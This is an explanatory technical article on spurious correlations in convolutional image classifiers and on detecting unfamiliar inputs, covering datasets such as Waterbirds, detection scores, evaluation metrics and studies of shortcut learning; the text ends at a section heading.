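# Spurious correlations in convolutional networks and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

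## Spurious features, unfamiliar inputs and how detection is measured

In image recognition, a spurious correlation is an association between a label and a property of the pictures that does not make their subject a member of the class. Photographs of ducks usually include water, for example, but water does not make a bird a duck. A classifier trained on such photographs may come to depend on the water. It may then misclassify a duck standing on a lawn, or accept a boat on a lake as a duck instead of flagging the picture as belonging to none of its training classes. Researchers disagree about why classifiers accept the boat. Some think the classifier learned the wrong cue, others that its training gave it no reason to learn the right one, and others that its internal features are adequate but the method of scoring them is flawed.

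### Convolutional networks and average loss

Much of the research on both failures uses convolutional neural networks. These networks take in an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A *filter* is a much smaller grid of weights, often three by three for each colour. In a convolution, the network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and then repeats this on the next patch. A filter with negative weights on its left side and matching positive weights on its right gives a large number where a dark area meets a brighter one to its right, and zero on a patch of even brightness. The output is a map of where that pattern occurs in the image.

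A *layer* applies many filters to the same input and usually replaces negative results with zero. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to arrangements as large as a wing or a shoreline. The filters are learned rather than designed by hand. Their weights start out random, or come from a network trained on other images, and training adjusts them.

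After the last convolutional layer, many networks average each map into a single number. These numbers are the *penultimate features*, written $h(x)$ for an image $x$; ResNet-18, a widely used network of eighteen layers, has 512 of them. The average runs over the whole picture, so a lake contributes to $h(x)$ as well as the bird swimming on it. The final layer then computes one number per class, the *logit*:

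$$z_k = w_k^\top h(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and the offset for class $k$. Logits can take any value. The *softmax* function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which serve as class probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Training needs a measure of error, the *loss*. For an image with correct label $y$ the usual choice is $-\log p_y(x)$, which is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of one and grows without limit as that probability falls. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation, seeks the weights $\theta$ that make the average over all $n$ training images as small as possible:

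$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i;\theta)$$

An optimiser takes a small batch of images, adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss on them, and repeats this thousands of times. The loss is calculated from the probability the network gives the correct label, regardless of which part of the image produced that probability.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds is a dataset built to make that omission matter. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection of bird species and pasted them onto new scenes. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, puffins and mallards, make up the class "waterbird", and every other species is a "landbird". In the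 training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

In a bird image, the *core features* are the properties of the bird that make the image a member of its class, such as the shape of the beak and feet. The background is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define the class. A spurious feature becomes a *shortcut* when a network relies on it in place of core features. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) uses the terms "invariant" and "environmental" features instead. Core and spurious features are harder to distinguish in ordinary photographs than in Waterbirds. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) counts a visual attribute as core if it is always part of the object's definition, which makes limbs a core feature of dogs, but acknowledges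 that even a more formal version of this definition leaves out other confounding factors.

Two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. The sizes below come from the breakdowns in *ExMap* (2024) and *SwordBench* (2026).

| Group | Training images | Background agrees with label? |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Yes (majority) |
| Landbird on water | 184 | No (minority) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Yes (majority) |
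| Waterbird on land | 56 | No (minority) |

*Correlation strength*, written $r$, is the share of a class's training images that carry the spurious feature associated with that class. It is 0.95 in the original Waterbirds. Ming and colleagues built versions with $r$ at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.5, each class appears equally often on land and water, so the background carries no information about the label. The share of birds on a given background that belong to the matching class can differ from $r$, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. In the original, 85% of the 1,241 birds on water are waterbirds, while 98% of the birds on land are landbirds.

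A classifier that ignored the bird and always gave a probability of 95% to the class that usually goes with the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly. Its average loss would be about 0.20, against 0.69 for a classifier that gave both classes even odds. Three quarters of that 0.20 comes from the 240 minority images, so training can still lower the loss by teaching the classifier to use the bird's shape, or any other peculiarity that sets those images apart. But even after that, discarding the background would raise the average loss, because where the bird is small, blurred or half hidden, the background still indicates the right class in nineteen images out of twenty.

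Researchers cannot detect the problem with an ordinary test set either, because they usually make one by splitting the available images at random, which preserves the correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are in the other two corners, and the moons are smaller. Shape, position or the number of white pixels is therefore enough to sort every picture in both the training set and a random test set, so researchers cannot tell from a perfect score which rule a network has learned. The Waterbirds researchers chose which background to paste each bird onto, so they could avoid this by putting half of each class on each background in the validation and test sets. The relevant measure is then *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest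 accuracy among the four groups, which is zero for the background-only classifier.

The other frequently used dataset, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities' faces, not composite images. Sagawa and colleagues used it for classifying hair as blond or dark, with gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, under 1%, show blond men. Ming and colleagues instead classified hair as grey or any other colour. In their training data, 82.9% of the grey-haired people are men and 82.9% of the rest are women, so $r$ is about 0.8. Results from the two tasks are not interchangeable, although papers call both CelebA.

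### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

An *in-distribution* (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data. The opposite term, "out-of-distribution" (OOD), has two meanings, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates as covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as in a cartoon of a cat for a network trained on photographs, or a street scene in fog. The correct label is still among the network's options, so the network should classify these *shifted inputs* correctly. Under semantic shift, the picture shows a class absent from training, such as a selfie sent to a food classifier. Every available label is wrong, so the network should flag these *unfamiliar inputs* instead of classifying them.

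Research on shortcuts mostly uses the first meaning. The o.o.d. test described by Geirhos and colleagues, for example, shows stars and moons in new positions, which a good classifier should still tell apart. Research on OOD detection mostly uses the second. *COOkeD* (2025) explicitly treats known classes with a changed appearance as in-distribution, on the ground that the classifier should handle them. The convention depends on the purpose, however. In industrial inspection, a scratched part belongs to the same class as an intact one, but the system should report the scratch.

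Many test collections mix the two kinds of shift. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) give the example of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of mostly object photographs, that must detect images from Places, a collection of scenes. Both the classes and the overall look of the pictures are new, so a detector could succeed by responding to either. Wang, Vaze and Han also describe a tension between classifying images correctly despite a change in style and detecting that change. A network that represents a sketched duck exactly as it represents a photographed one classifies both correctly, but a detector can't use that representation to tell that one of them was a sketch.

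A waterbird in a bamboo forest belongs to a known class, so the network should classify it even though such images are rare in training. A boat on a lake is an unfamiliar input, although it shares its background with a thousand training images. Ming and colleagues call this spurious OOD.

### Detection scores

A detector computes a *detection score* $S(x)$ from the trained network. It accepts the image $x$ as familiar if $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold, and flags it otherwise. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar image; some of the original papers use the opposite sign. All five detectors work on a trained classifier without retraining it. *Output-based* detectors use the logits or probabilities, and *feature-based* detectors use distances among the penultimate features. For a network trained on Waterbirds, an output-based detector uses two numbers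 per image.

**Maximum softmax probability.** Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the probability of the predicted class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

It measures how strongly the network favours one known class over the others. With $K$ classes it cannot fall below $1/K$, which is 50% for Waterbirds.

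**Maximum logit.** Softmax divides probability among classes that look alike. If an image shows a dog that could be any of three similar breeds, with a logit of 10 for each and far lower logits elsewhere, the highest probability is only a third, though the image is plainly of a dog. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore use the largest logit before any such division:

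$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

It measures the absolute strength of the evidence for the best class, 10 in this case. However, the score ignores every other logit, as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out.

**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, pool the evidence for all classes. They borrow the term energy from physics, where low energy marks the likelier state, so the detection score is the energy with its sign reversed:

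$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is a constant, usually 1. The largest logit contributes most to the sum, so the score is a smooth approximation of the maximum. At $T=1$ it exceeds the largest logit by at most $\log K$. The three-breed dog scores about 11.1. At the same temperature, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus this score, so softmax removes the overall level of the logits and keeps only their differences. Logits of 10 and 2 give a top probability of 99.97%, as do logits of 5 and −3, but the energy scores are about 10 and 5. Liu and colleagues show a real example in which a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

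**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, leave the logits aside. They compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the penultimate features over the training images of each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around those means and which of them vary together. The score is

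$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre, relative to the normal spread in each direction. If the training features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same deviation adds a hundred times as much to the squared distance in the second direction. The method treats every class as a Gaussian with the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that classes of that form would yield a softmax classifier, but a network can have a softmax layer without having Gaussian features.

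**Nearest-neighbour distance.** Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the assumption about shape. They scale every feature vector to length one, $u(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, measure the distance from the new image to each training image, and take the $k$-th smallest:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert u(x) - u_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $u_{(k)}$ is the scaled feature vector of the $k$-th closest training image. The score measures how sparse the training images are around the new one. The authors set $k$ to 50 for a training set of 50,000 images. Scaling keeps the direction of the feature vector but discards its length, whereas the maximum logit and the energy score both depend on length because logits grow with it.

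### FPR95 and AUROC

Researchers evaluate a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. One common measure is *FPR95*, where FPR stands for false positive rate and "positive" means accepted as familiar. Suppose there are 1,000 images of each kind. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 950 of the familiar images, which they can do without any knowledge of the unfamiliar ones. If 744 unfamiliar images also pass the threshold, FPR95 is 74.4%. The detector has correctly rejected 256 unfamiliar images and wrongly rejected 50 familiar ones. A lower FPR95 is better. A perfect detector gets 0%, and one that assigns scores at random gets about 95%.

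*AUROC* doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counted as half. The 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images form a million pairs, so if the familiar image scores higher in 800,000 of them, with no ties, AUROC is 80%. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower value means the detector tends to rank the unfamiliar images as more familiar. The name stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of familiar images accepted against the share of unfamiliar images accepted as the threshold changes. The area under that curve equals the chance defined above.

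The FPR95 of 74.4% fixes only one point on that curve, so the AUROC could still lie anywhere between about 24% and 96%. The two measures can differ because AUROC depends on the scores of all the familiar images, while FPR95 depends on them only through the threshold, the score that 95% of them reach. If 60 of the 1,000 familiar images score very low, the threshold must drop low enough to admit ten of them, and it may then admit most of the unfamiliar images too, however well the detector ranks the other 940.

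Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar images are, which makes results easy to compare between test sets but can mislead in practice. If the same detector, with the same threshold, processes 10,000 images of which only 100 are unfamiliar, it will flag about 26 of the unfamiliar images and 495 of the familiar ones.

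## The evidence that convolutional networks rely on spurious features

Researchers test whether a network relies on a spurious feature by changing the feature while leaving the object alone, or by showing the feature without the object. They have the most control when they draw or mark the images themselves. Tests on photographs leave more room for other explanations, but photographs are more like the images that classifiers process in practice.

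### Positions and rare marks

Geirhos and colleagues drew 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half of stars and half of moons, and kept each shape to its own two quarters of the image. In 2,000 test images, they placed the shapes at random. A fully connected network, whose first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, classified all the training images correctly but only 51.0% of the test images, close to chance, because it had learned where the shapes were. A convolutional network trained on the same images scored 100% on both sets.

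The convolutional network could hardly have learned the position rule, because it averaged its feature maps over the whole image, which gave a star in one corner nearly the same final features as a star in another. Architecture can therefore block a shortcut before training begins, but this architecture blocks only shortcuts that depend on location, since averaging removes information about where a pattern occurs but not how much of it there is. The moons in the test images were still smaller than the stars, so a rule that counted white pixels could also have scored 100%, and the result doesn't prove that the network learned shape.

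Every training image in that experiment contained the misleading cue. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, asked how few such images would be enough to mislead a network. They used three standard collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, and objects such as airplanes), each with ten classes and 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They added a fixed pattern to some of the training images in one class, such as the digit zero, and trained networks as usual. Of the seven patterns they tested, three were small marks, three were random noise of different strengths spread over the whole image, and one resembled the digit one.

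To measure the effect, they added the pattern $s$ to each of $m$ test images and compared the probability of the target class $c$ before and after:

$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,p_c(x_i+s)-p_c(x_i) > \frac{1}{K}\,\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. With $K=10$ classes, the score is the share of test images for which the pattern raises the probability of the target class by more than ten percentage points. For the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly in all three collections when the number of marked training images went from zero to three. In some cases, one marked image among 60,000 was enough.

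The correlation strength $r$ is below 0.001, since only three images in a class of about 5,000 are marked. However, every marked image belongs to the target class, so the mark always indicates that class. Accuracy dropped significantly on marked images but barely changed on unmarked test images, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem.

A network can have a high spurious score without making many errors. If the pattern raises the predicted probability that a seven is a zero from 1% to 12%, the image counts towards the score, though the network may still classify it as a seven. The added pattern was also identical in every marked image, whereas real backgrounds, such as lakes, vary. The experiment therefore shows the minimum number of examples needed to learn an ideal cue, and networks probably need more to learn a background.

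### Cues in ImageNet photographs

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet for cues that can produce a class label on their own. For each class, they multiplied each penultimate feature of the training images by its weight in the class's logit, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these weighted features vary most. Each direction adds a measurable amount to the logit, and the training images for which that amount is largest often share something visible. For "hummingbird", one direction corresponds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%. One person inspected ten directions per class, taking about 45 seconds for each class, and a second person checked the findings. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

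The researchers then searched nine million photographs for ones that show the cue without the object. Four convolutional networks classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They also classified photographs of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees. The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, contains 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Networks are scored by AUROC, the chance that a photograph of the class receives a higher probability for that class than a photograph of the cue alone. A network that ignored the cues should score close to 100%. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network, averaged 80.3% after training on the standard ImageNet. A version first trained on a larger ImageNet, which has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, averaged 91.0%.

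Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of the four networks had given it the wrong label. The test set therefore shows that these failures exist in many classes, but it can't be used to estimate how often the networks would label a randomly chosen photograph of a bird feeder as a hummingbird. The count of 322 may also be too low, because human inspectors can find only cues they recognise, and networks can use fine patterns that people hardly see.

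These photographs do not contain the object. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, kept the object and varied its size. They cut out the rectangle around each object and filled the hole with generated background. They then pasted the rectangle onto either that background or a randomly chosen one, at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner. They call the resulting dataset Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a fifty-layer relative of ResNet-18. ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

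| Share of image filled by the pasted rectangle | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 25% | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |

Moving the object to the corner lowers accuracy by at most six points, and by almost nothing on a random background. Shrinking it from a quarter of the image to a sixteenth lowers accuracy by between 27 and 40 points. Part of this drop is unrelated to spurious features, because a smaller object has fewer pixels and is harder to recognise anywhere. Keeping size and position fixed shows the effect of the background. For a centred object, a random background lowers accuracy by 19 points at the largest size and 30 at the smallest, where it removes more than three quarters of the remaining accuracy. This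 comparison still combines two effects, since the object's own background helps the network and a foreign one may suggest another class. The pasted rectangles also have visible edges and include a strip of the original scene.

A similar pattern appears in unedited photographs. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) collected 15 ImageNet classes with especially strong spurious cues. They found that the objects in these classes are smaller and less central than those in a comparison set where networks relied less on such cues.

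A watermark is an even simpler shortcut than a background. Many training images of the class "carton" (a cardboard box) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a contact there. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that none of the carton images in ImageNet's validation set has this watermark. ResNet-50 classifies 48% of those images correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

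That gap alone proves little, because some classes are harder than others. Li and colleagues tested the watermark's effect by adding a similar one to every validation image, creating a test set called ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, and the average probability it assigned to "carton" across all images rose from 0.07% to 7.6%. Its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Part of this fall may have occurred because the watermark covers the middle of the picture, where the object usually is. That is less likely to explain the gain on cartons, since covering part of a box should make it harder to recognise. All the models in their main comparison, including some trained on billions of images from the web, gained 8 to 52 points of accuracy on cartons.

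### Several shortcuts at once

A photograph usually contains more than one cue that could serve as a shortcut. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two such cues together. Each image has a car in the centre, a background and another object to the car's right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects include cows and horses.

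In the training set, the background agrees with the car in 95% of images, and so does the extra object, independently of the background. Both agree in 90.25% of images, only the background in 4.75%, only the extra object in 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%. The test set contains each combination equally often. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way and measured 97.6% accuracy on the test set when they weighted each combination by its frequency in the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower on images where only the background disagreed with the car, 11.2 points lower where only the extra object did, and 69.2 points lower where both did. Accuracy in that last group was 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

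Li and colleagues then tried to remove one shortcut at a time. They used Group DRO, a method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, which puts more weight on groups with high loss. When the groups were based on the car and its background, the accuracy drop from an unusual background shrank from about 15 points to 4, but the drop from an unusual extra object grew from about 11 to 27. When the groups were based on the car and the extra object, the drop from an unusual object almost vanished, but the drop from an unusual background doubled to 31. They also tried a simpler method, discarding images until all groups were the same size. Using it to balance the extra objects increased the drop from an unusual background even more, to 60 points.

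The trade-off follows from how the dataset was built, because the extra object still predicts the label 95% of the time once the background no longer helps to lower the training loss. Discarding images also removes at least nine tenths of the training set, so the network trains on far fewer cars. Group DRO discards no images but still strengthened the other shortcut. When Li and colleagues gave it the labels of both cues, it reduced the accuracy lost to each. The accuracy lost when both cues were unusual fell from 69 points to 16, although weighted accuracy also fell, from 97.6% to 91.6%.

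Methods that use no labels for the cues can also reduce reliance on one cue while increasing reliance on another. CutMix, a common technique that pastes patches of one training image onto another, cut the loss from an unusual object to 4.8 points but raised the loss from an unusual background to 45.0. Li and colleagues' remedy trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combines their outputs. It reduced the losses to 2.1 and 2.7 points, and to 5.9 with both cues unusual, but it works only for shortcuts that someone has already identified.

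The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues retrained the final layer of ResNet-50 on images with altered textures. After retraining, the model lost 64.0 points of accuracy on stylised images, down from 69.4, but a watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so that six-point increase amounts to three images. Several other increases that they count as strengthened shortcuts are only tenths of a point.

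### The dispute over texture

Texture is a less clear example of a spurious feature than a watermark, because it belongs to the object. Wrinkled grey skin is part of an elephant's appearance, so a network that uses it is not strictly relying on a spurious feature. Using texture becomes a problem when the network ignores everything else that defines the class.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks classify objects by shape or by texture, using pictures in which the two disagree. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, elephant and bottle. They then used a style-transfer program to produce 1,280 combinations, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50 chose the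 texture 77.9% of the time, while people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Three older convolutional networks chose the texture 57% to 83% of the time.

The same architecture can learn to prefer shape when its training data changes. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original images.

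In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the design of the conflict test. The transferred textures also carried colour and pieces of outline. They filled the background as well as the object, which favours texture in a network that averages over the whole picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

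Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they allowed convolutional networks to choose any ImageNet class, the networks' outputs matched the shape in only 4% of the conflict images on average, and the texture in 21%. Their new test uses separate images of clean shapes and clean textures, and measures how high the correct class ranks among all the network's outputs. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But Kim and colleagues selected classes whose shape or texture is easy to recognise and aimed for a balance between the two, so a value near 0.5 partly reflects that choice. Their test also includes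 no images in which shape and texture compete.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one type of information at a time in 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, rather than putting different types in conflict, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. Shuffling a three-by-three grid of patches disrupts an image's overall outline, and shuffling a six-by-six grid also breaks up the parts, which they call local shape. A smoothing filter that largely preserves edges weakens texture, and conversion to grey removes colour. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 83% of its accuracy without the overall outline, 80% with weakened texture and 92% without colour, but only 28% without local shape. People kept 76% without local shape. A newer training recipe raised ResNet-50's figure to 62%, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, so reliance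 varies with the training method and the data.

The conflict test measures which cue determines the network's answer when two cues point to different classes. Suppression measures how much accuracy depends on a cue when everything else still points to the right class. The same network can therefore follow texture in the conflict test and still classify images correctly when texture is suppressed. Suppose that a class's logit is 6 if only the texture matches, 4 if only the outline matches, and 3 if neither does. A cat with elephant skin then scores 6 for elephant and 4 for cat, so the network answers "elephant". An ordinary elephant without its texture scores 4 for elephant and 3 for every other class, so the network classifies it correctly.

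Two studies that both use suppression disagree more directly. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that a larger drop in accuracy may only mean that one alteration destroyed more information than the other. This is a concern for Burgert and colleagues' study because, by their own measurements, their smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape signal.

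Jiang and colleagues therefore put the alterations on a common scale. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, which involve no neural network, and computed $J$, the spread between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. The damage done by an alteration is

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. It is zero if the classes remain as easy to separate as before, and 0.5 if the ratio has halved. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy when blurring weakened the texture than when a distortion bent the shapes. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the networks rely more on texture.

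The index corrects a real flaw, but the two studies also altered images in different ways. Burgert and colleagues had found that a typical Gaussian blur, the kind that Jiang and colleagues used, removes about a third of the shape signal along with most of the texture. Bending an image leaves neighbouring parts connected, whereas shuffling small patches separates them. Networks that depend on local shape could therefore do badly under blur and shuffling but fairly well under bending, which would fit both sets of results. The index also depends on hand-designed measurements, which may miss information that a network uses. In both studies, the networks relied heavily on fine, local detail, but the results do not settle whether to call that detail texture or shape.

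### Cues that outweigh core features

These experiments judge a network by its output. If the output follows a cue, the network may have failed to learn the core features, or it may have learned them and given them too little weight. Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish a classifier that only learns to associate feeders with hummingbirds from one that also learns what hummingbirds look like. Photographs of empty feeders can't show which case applies, because they contain no hummingbirds. Jiang and colleagues note that a network's intermediate layers may still encode shape when texture determines its answer.

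The ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues trained on UrbanCars must have learned a good deal about the cars, although it also relied on the background and the extra object. A classifier that ignored the car would give the same answer for a sedan and a truck shown in an alley with a cow, so it would be right about one and wrong about the other. Only the cow is misleading for the sedan, and only the alley is misleading for the truck. Averaged over all images with exactly one misleading cue, such a classifier would be right half the time. The ResNet-50 was right on 82.3% of the images where only the background was misleading and 86.4% of those where only the object was. When both were misleading, its accuracy was 28.4%, so in most of those images the two cues outweighed what it had learned about the cars.

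## Why training favours some features over others

A network can learn a core feature and still give more weight to a less reliable one. A classifier with only two inputs can show how this begins.

### Two features and one gradient

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature has size 1 and always matches the label, so $x_c = y$. The spurious feature has size 3 and matches the label in 90% of examples, so $x_s = 3y$ in the majority and $-3y$ in the minority. The larger size stands for a stronger signal, such as a background that fills most of a photograph. Logistic regression, which amounts to a network without hidden layers, computes $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$ and predicts the sign of the result. Multiplying that result by $y$ gives the *margin*, which is positive when the prediction is right:

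$$m_{\text{maj}} = w_c + 3w_s \qquad m_{\text{min}} = w_c - 3w_s$$

The loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_c = \eta\,(0.9\,p + 0.1\,q) \qquad \Delta w_s = 3\eta\,(0.9\,p - 0.1\,q)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the wrong label in the majority and the minority. Both are one half when the weights are zero. The first step is therefore $0.5\eta$ for the core weight and $1.2\eta$ for the spurious weight, a ratio of 1 to 2.4. The spurious weight grows faster, although the feature predicts the label less well, because its size more than makes up for the examples in which it misleads.

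With a learning rate of 1, the core weight is 0.5 and the spurious weight is 1.2 after one step. The margin is 4.1 in the majority and −3.1 in the minority, so the classifier is confident in both groups but wrong about the minority. The minority makes up a tenth of the examples but now accounts for more than 95% of the total loss. It therefore dominates the second step, which lowers the spurious weight to 0.96 and raises the core weight to 0.61. Examples from both groups keep increasing the core weight, while the spurious weight eventually settles near 0.37. Once the core weight is more than three times the spurious weight, the classifier gets the minority right as well.

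In this example, the network relies on the shortcut only temporarily. Learning a spurious feature faster explains why a network uses it first, but not why the network still relies on it at the end of training.

### Simple and available features

Early work described the favoured features as simple. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, where either part alone determined the label. They then randomised one part of the test images at a time. The networks still ranked the two classes perfectly when the photographs were randomised, but no better than chance when the digits were, so they had ignored the photographs.

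A feature's simplicity is hard to define. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies used partly artificial images because they lacked a general definition of a feature. Hermann and colleagues (2024) instead distinguished a feature's *predictability*, how well it matches the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network learns it. They controlled availability by changing how much of the image a feature occupied. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, adapted both measures to photographs. By their measure, the core feature in the two-input example has a predictability of 1 and the spurious feature 0.8, but the spurious feature is more available.

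Another measure of ease is the number of layers a network needs to classify an image. Baldock and colleagues introduced this measure, called *prediction depth*, in 2021. At each layer, the method uses the network's features to find the training images most similar to the given image, then takes a vote among their labels to predict its class. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the predicted class no longer changes. It depends on the network as well as the image.

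In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) used this measure to test whether spurious features do harm only when they are easier than the core features. They stacked two small images, with the upper one as the spurious feature and the lower one as the core feature. Both features matched the label in every training example. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked the upper image and measured accuracy on the lower one alone, where guessing gives 50%.

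| Spurious feature (mean depth) | Core feature (mean depth) | Accuracy on core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digit (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Airplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Airplane or car (6.8) | Digit (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese character, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | 68.8% |

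A spurious feature that was easier than the core feature usually left the network unable to use the core feature at all, while a harder one did almost no harm, even though it predicted the label perfectly. The result for the last pair is less clear because accuracy varied widely between its four runs. The training sets also contained no minority images, so nothing in training corrected an early reliance on one feature. When core features are blurred or hidden, as they often are in real images, a network might benefit from learning even a difficult spurious feature.

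Murali and colleagues found a similar pattern in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a drain often appears in X-rays of patients who have the condition. A DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 94% of the time when the sick patients had drains and 74% of the time when they did not. The mean prediction depth was 53 layers with drains and 75 without. Patients with drains may also differ from the others in other ways, so the drain may not account for the whole gap.

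### Why a shortcut can last

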